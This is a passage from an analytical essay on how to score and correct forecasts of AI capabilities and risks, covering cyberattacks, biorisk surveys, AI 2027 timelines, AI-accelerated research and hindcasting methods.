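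The real evidence so far looks similar. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026, British officials said technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. It also reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them. Fast repairs may have kept attacks down, or attackers may have been slow to use the new tools. If attackers are slow, the effect on attacks will look too weak at first, much as warming does because the oceans delay it. The NCSC expects such a delay, and warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents within months.

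Published incident counts can't yet show whether forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks were accurate. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The number of bans depends on how many people use Anthropic's models and how hard the company looks for abuse, and it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) counts attacks, but the total alone doesn't show how many involved AI.

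Jackson and colleagues add that vulnerability databases seldom record whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, fewer attacks without AI will also be available for comparison. In its 2024 forecast, the NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had used AI effectively, but by that test a rise from any cause would confirm the forecast.

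### OpenAI's risk levels

Forecasts of published risk levels can be checked directly, without tracing an attack back to AI. Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four categories, before accounting for safeguards. Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast whether each rating would rise by the end of 2025. The table gives the median forecasts, as Epoch AI reported them, with the Brier score for each.

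| Category | Rise | Median forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Lapsed | – |

The average score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every question would have earned. The crowd leaned the right way on two of the three questions, but its large error on the other one raised the average. Three ratings by one company in one year are too few to judge the forecasters.

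The average also depends on a disputed ruling on the biological question. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025 and dropped persuasion, which it said it would handle through usage rules and investigations of misuse. It kept a biological and chemical category but defined it differently. In May, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland therefore expected to void the biological question as well (*AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Epoch AI later reported it as a yes. If the organisers had voided it, the average would have been 0.14 and the forecasters would have looked fairly good.

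A model could meet OpenAI's old definition of "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Many forecasters thought truly new threats were out of reach, and Epoch AI believes they were right. These forecasters also doubted that AI would help non-experts much, which Epoch AI considers their main mistake because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet that part of the definition.

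Strictly, though, the question was about what OpenAI would report. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result. Some respondents expected it to under-report, because a high rating would bring scrutiny. A cautious company might instead raise a rating before the evidence is firm, which would make a precaution look like a rise in risk. An organiser can guard against both problems by naming an outside evaluator in advance to apply the original definition if the company changes it. Questions that lapse should stay on the published list, so that readers can see what the company stopped measuring.

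### Forecasts of biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, collected forecasts that separate capability from safeguards. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change under various assumptions. A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the median expert's answers:

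| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The strong safeguards were measures to stop people from tricking AI models into helping them, and a law requiring companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%.

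Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, more than five years earlier. By the median expert's own figures, correcting this error would multiply the estimated risk by five.

A later survey casts doubt on that multiplication. After AI had passed the test, the same institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the risk in 2028, and their median forecast was again 0.3%. They were different people, and the question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Even so, if passing the test raised the risk to 1.5%, the second group should have given a higher figure. Perhaps the experts in the first study took a pass by early 2026 as a sign that AI in general would be moving very fast, or perhaps the second group assumed better safeguards.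 Organisers can check for such discrepancies by asking the same people again once a condition has come true.

The second survey also produced a risk forecast that was too high. Its participants predicted the results of a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model part of the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The trial therefore tested capability without safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the forecasts with the share of people who completed all three core tasks:

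| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasts of how many people would succeed were clearly too high. A rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. The evidence on how much AI helped is much weaker. With four successes in one group and five in the other, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every forecast in the table. Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists were furthest off on the success rates, but the ratio they forecast is the closest to this estimate.

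People with AI also got further through the work. More of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Counting only finished work therefore misses some of AI's help, although an incomplete attempt does no harm in itself.

Parry and colleagues showed the trial's results to 65 of the forecasters and asked for their estimates again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the disagreement in the first round, when the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The trial tested only one of the steps between AI and an epidemic, so most of the disagreement must be about the other steps.

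Forecasters also said how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial gave different results. The median risk would be 1.3% if half of the people with AI succeeded, and 0.3% if 5% did. They expect 7% to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Anyone who repeats the trial can therefore score their forecasts of AI capability and, in part, their view of how much that capability affects the risk.

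The two surveys suggest that forecasters made errors that partly cancel. They expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a difficult written test, and they overestimated how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with its help. A risk estimate that contained both errors could look reasonable, as Mitchell's 1970 temperature projection did, but become inaccurate if someone corrected only one of them.

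### Public concern

The AI Digest volunteers expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll, about three times the real share. The error was only 1.4 percentage points, but their skill score was by far their worst. It was between −4.6 and −6.9 relative to a forecast of no change, depending on which months of 2024 are used for the starting figure.

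A forecast of 2% would have put technology level with crime, education and race relations in Gallup's figures for April 2025, though it may have seemed cautious. A few people forecast more than 5%, arguing that job losses and fears about safety would make attention surge. Epoch AI suspects that many others simply picked a low round number.

The poll is a demanding measure of concern, because someone can be very worried about AI and still name inflation or immigration as the bigger problem. The result therefore doesn't show that concern was absent, or even that it failed to grow. A better survey would also measure how worried people are about AI specifically. The error matters for a risk forecast because public pressure is one route to new safeguards, so a forecaster who expects too much alarm may also expect too much precaution.

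### Accuracy and estimates of extinction risk

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, and accuracy on questions that have resolved may not show whose forecast to trust. The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of the likelihood of various catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

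This is weak evidence that accuracy and extinction estimates are unrelated. Many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and the groups of participants hardly differed in accuracy, so any correlation would have been hard to detect. But it does remove a common argument for dismissing one side. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's estimates. Neither the superforecasters' records on other subjects nor the specialists' better forecasts of AI benchmarks show which side's estimates are right.

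The tournament also tested how well people could predict one another's answers. Those who did this better gave lower estimates of extinction risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But predicting opinions is a different skill from predicting events, and a group whose members agree closely can still be wrong.

It therefore makes more sense to weight these forecasters separately on capability, safeguards and harm, wherever they have a record, than to use a single overall accuracy score. The tournament's AI experts forecast capability better than its superforecasters did. Superforecasters came closest on how many novices would succeed in the laboratory trial, though the differences between groups there could be chance. Someone estimating biological risk could give more weight to the experts on what AI will be able to do and to superforecasters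 on how much practical use novices will make of it. Nobody has a record on the last step, from capable attackers to a catastrophe, so the fairest course is to weight both groups equally and publish the whole range.

More results will come in 2030, when the tournament's next large set of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Such results may still change few minds about extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people who disagreed about AI had a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between them, and they expected one of the best near-term questions they could find to narrow it by only about one point.

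## Using the scores to correct current forecasts

A forecaster whose old predictions ran too fast can use the score to correct the ones still open. The simplest correction stretches the whole schedule:

corrected date = start date + (forecast date − start date) / pace multiplier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Averaged over categories of predictions for 2025, progress was at 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last from 32 to 51 months after publication, or December 2027 to June 2029. This agrees with the range Lifland and Kokotajlo gave, late 2027 to mid-2029.

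The correction has to be applied from the date of publication. Someone who makes it at the end of 2025 might divide the 12 months left until January 2027 by 0.65 and get July 2027. That is five months too early, because only about six months of the scenario had happened in the first nine months. Adding the missing three months to the 12 gives 15, and 15 / 0.65 is 23 months, which again gives December 2027.

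| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as published) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | December 2029 |

The lowest pace comes from the same 2025 data as the 65% figure, averaged differently, and the 75% and 90% figures are within the range the team gave in August 2026. Relying on a single prediction would be much worse. By one count, SWE-bench Verified scores rose at 0.19 times the predicted pace, which would delay the start of the takeoff until 2034, while revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

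Dividing by one number also assumes that whatever drove progress in 2025 will keep growing as it did then. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of training compute and of the research workforce to slow. They first set their newer model so that takeoff came at the 65% dates without any slowdown, then put the slowdown back in. This moved the start of the range about half a year later, to mid-2028, and the end a full year later, to mid-2030, because more of the slow period falls before the end. Their model leaves out AI's help in designing better chips, and including it would make the dates earlier.

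### A year of revisions

The AI Futures Project has changed its own forecasts several times since, and the changes show how little one year of data can settle. During 2025 its dates moved later. Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks went from 2031 in April to 2035 in November, partly because the team had corrected its timelines model. In 2026 the dates moved earlier:

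| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human programmers. The last row shows a harder milestone, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

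AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April revision. New models had stayed on the fast trend on METR's revised tasks, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80%-success horizon that an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

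A rough calculation separates the effect of faster doubling from that of the changed milestone. METR put Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours at 50% success, so it was perhaps 2.4 hours at 80%. If a working year has 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 11.3 doublings away and a one-year horizon is 9.7. With steady doubling, the wait falls from 62 months to 39. Averaged over both orders of applying the changes, faster doubling accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. The other third comes from a new judgement about what the milestone requires, which no measurement could have settled.

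By August the team had added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The method's weak point is its estimate of current uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. The date moves to spring 2030 with a current uplift of 1.04 and to September 2027 with 4.

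The largest revision followed METR's study of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the team, had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all predicted it would arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. This was a very large change for Lifland, who in August had given only a 10% chance that even an automated coder would arrive by June 2027.

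Part of the new forecast comes from filtering the old model. The team kept the model's parameter ranges but looked only at runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the median date later. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering is a reasonable way to use new data, but here it relies on fewer than 4% of the model's runs. When so few runs match the data, the model's structure may be wrong as well as its parameters. The team looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

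If the latest evidence is right, the 2025 revisions went the wrong way. But none of the milestones has been reached yet, and the November dates may prove as wrong as the earlier ones. Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the first two were too small, though three is a small sample.

Forecasters should also compare the measured pace with the pace they expected. A grade of 65% was a reason to lengthen the scenario's timeline, but not for Kokotajlo to move his own dates later, because his median had already allowed for a slower pace than the scenario's.

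### Correcting inputs and correcting the model

In the earlier worked example, a forecaster expected effective compute to grow by 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and capability to rise 10 points per OOM. The true figures were 4 OOMs and 7 points. Suppose the forecaster now projects the next four years, and capability still rises 7 points per OOM. The correct projection is 28 points if compute grows by 4 OOMs again and 14 if growth halves.

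| Correction | Projection if compute grows by 4 OOMs | Projection if compute grows by 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Pace multiplier of 1.4 | 28 | 28 |
| Inputs only | 40 | 20 |
| Inputs and response | 28 | 14 |

The pace multiplier works as well as the full correction while the inputs keep growing as before, but it overshoots by a factor of two when their growth slows. Correcting only the inputs can be worse than making no correction, because the forecaster's two mistakes partly cancelled each other out.

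To correct an input error, the forecaster replaces the assumed growth of compute with the measured growth and reruns the model, as Crox did in the first of his two changes to Davidson's model. This takes little judgement about the past, but the forecaster still has to assume a rate of future growth. Someone who was wrong about compute by a factor of 100 should give a wide range for it in the next forecast.

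To correct a model error, the forecaster needs a new estimate of the response to compute, not more data on compute. The estimate should preferably come from evidence other than the miss, such as families of AI models trained with the same algorithms. If there is too little evidence for a new estimate, the forecaster should widen the range. RealClimate used the miss in Hansen's Scenario B to re-estimate climate sensitivity, and also widened the range.

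The forecast range should be at least wide enough to allow for another miss as large as the old one. In the example, the forecaster's response was too high by a factor of 1.43. Dividing and multiplying 7 by that factor gives a range of 4.9 to 10 points per OOM, or about 20 to 40 points if compute grows by 4 OOMs. The real range should probably be wider, because one miss is little evidence of how large misses usually are.

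If a forecast's starting figure was wrong, the forecaster should correct that figure and leave the growth rate unchanged unless there is separate evidence against it.

### When AI speeds up its own development

Both corrections assume that a response measured in the past will hold in the future. Feedback can break that assumption because it makes inputs depend on outcomes. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback into three links: more capable AI does more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort makes AI more capable.

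Suppose that training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year and better algorithms add 0.5, for a total of 1.2 OOMs of growth in effective compute. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, effective compute grows by 1.7 OOMs a year, while training compute still grows by 0.7. The response to training compute has then risen by about 40%, and a forecaster who uses the old figure will project too little progress.

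The best current evidence is METR's study, which compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the preceding year and a half, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It found a smaller acceleration when it included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

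Other trend lines also fit the same data points. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, suggests a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. As with the gains from reasoning models, a lasting change of slope would bring distant dates forward by much more than a jump would. Todd's earlier *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that an unusually large increase in training compute for one model would cause a jump that the company could not keep repeating. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

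It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Cotra reasons that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast if AI has doubled overall progress. Better algorithms supply only part of progress, and finding them takes experimental compute as well as labour. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the compute stays on trend, her reasoning amounts to:

speed-up of progress = c + (1 − c) × √(labour uplift)

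Here c is the share of ordinary progress that comes from training compute. If c is between a third and a half, doubling progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and labour uplift of about 6 to 9. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, and raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Applying the formula to the available estimates of labour uplift, without that last adjustment, gives:

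| Evidence | Labour uplift | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of OpenAI researchers | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Code merged at Anthropic | More than 2 | More than 1.2 |
| Informal polls of Anthropic staff | 12 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

None of these is a direct measurement. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) derived the first figure by using researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the answers leave out some of AI's help. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, derived the second figure starting from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, but others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. In the polls, staff picked an emoji to report how much the latest model had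 sped up their work. Tadepalli calculates that even an uplift of 7 would mean Anthropic should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models, and doubts that its researchers would agree.

Tadepalli also thinks METR gave too little weight to experimental compute. If Anthropic had twice as much as its earlier trend implied, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast. The company would have good reason to buy more, because researchers who get more done have more ideas to test. This helps forecasters somewhat, because experimental compute can be measured and projected. But outsiders can't work out how much of the faster progress comes from compute while METR's most informative evidence remains redacted.

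Data on ordinary work suggest slower change. Naam finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario implies task horizons at 80% success more than 110 times as long as those recorded inside OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the horizon in the scenario.

Forecasters should not automatically apply a correction for one milestone to the next. Davidson treats METR's results as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until superintelligence, because compute shortages could still hold it back. Tadepalli adds that the study has no bearing on whether an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else, which may require data that is slow to collect. A forecaster can use recent data to estimate each step of the feedback loop separately, then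 publish one date with the feedback and one without it.

### Hindcasts of current models

A modeller can get some evidence of a current model's accuracy without waiting for 2027. They can start the model in, say, January 2024 with only the data available then, and compare its results with what happened by 2026.

A hindcast has to use the figures people had at the time, before later corrections. One that starts from METR's revised time horizon for GPT-4, for example, uses information that nobody had in 2024.

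Tuning is harder to prevent. Lifland and Kokotajlo write that if they had used their newer model in April 2025, real progress that year would have scored between 0.66 and 1.04 times its predicted pace. They finished that model at the end of 2025, though, so it had the advantage of the year it was tested on. Several precautions limit the problem:

- The modeller estimates every parameter again from data before the start date. Where a parameter rests on judgement, the hindcast uses the range that people had published by then.
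- The model runs from several start dates, including one just before a change in the trend, such as mid-2024, before reasoning models.
- The modeller chooses the scoring rule and baseline before looking at any results, and reports every version tried.

The coding uplift method shows how much freedom a modeller still has. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 4 in April 2026, up from 1.25 seven months earlier, so uplift minus 1 had doubled about every two months. Extending that for six months gives an uplift of about 25 in October. The AI Futures Project thought Mythos Preview had been unusually far ahead of the trend, so it used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which gives 11. The October poll gave 12, but a modeller who chose between the two rates after seeing that result would have learned nothing about the method. The April survey and the October poll also used different questions, and both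 relied on self-reports from staff.

No precaution removes a modeller's knowledge of history. For example, someone who builds a model in 2026 and includes a term for reasoning techniques already knows that those techniques worked.

Asking a language model thousands of old questions and telling it to answer as if it were January 2022 doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 competition-level forecasting questions, comparing models told to pretend they didn't know the outcome with models that really didn't know. A 52% gap in performance remained, as measured by the Brier score.

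Asking the models to reason step by step did not suppress their knowledge of later events, even when the written reasoning mentioned nothing after the cutoff date. Models built for reasoning were worse at pretending not to know, although their reasoning looked better. A researcher therefore can't detect the leak by reading the explanation. Li and colleagues advise against measuring forecasting ability by asking models to pretend not to know what happened.

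The leak would be especially misleading for AI forecasts. A model trained on text about GPT-4 can't exclude GPT-4's results when it estimates how benchmark scores respond to compute, so it may recommend a parameter that fits the hindcast very well. A cleaner test uses a model whose training data end before the start date and gives it only documents archived by then. Such a model will usually be weaker than current ones, so a poor result may reflect that weakness. For recent start dates, new models can be tested on events after their training data end, but few of those questions will have resolved.

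### What to publish with a forecast

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic credit for making a prediction about powerful AI at all, but wishes that it had been more precise and had included intermediate predictions. Forecasters can avoid most of the difficulties of scoring by publishing the following on the day they make the forecast:

1. A path for each input, with dates and units. "Compute will grow quickly" is no use to a scorer, but "the largest known training run will use 3×10²⁷ FLOP by December 2027" is. The path should include the starting value and its source.
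2. The response, as a number with a range, such as 10 to 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index per OOM of effective compute. If the forecaster expects AI to speed up research, the strength of that effect needs its own number.
3. The outcome measure, including the version of the benchmark, the success rate, and a substitute in case the measure changes or stops.
4. Probabilities. For a date or quantity, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are enough for a basic score. The author of a scenario should state whether it is a median or a single most likely course of events.
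5. Predictions for intermediate dates, perhaps every six months, so that a scorer can see whether an error is in the inputs or the response before the final date arrives.
6. An archived copy of the text, code, parameter values and data, kept somewhere the forecaster can't alter it. Later corrections go beside the original.
7. A named grader who did not help to make the forecast, along with the baseline, the scoring rule and the date of grading. The forecaster should also state whether the total error or the error in the response is the main score.
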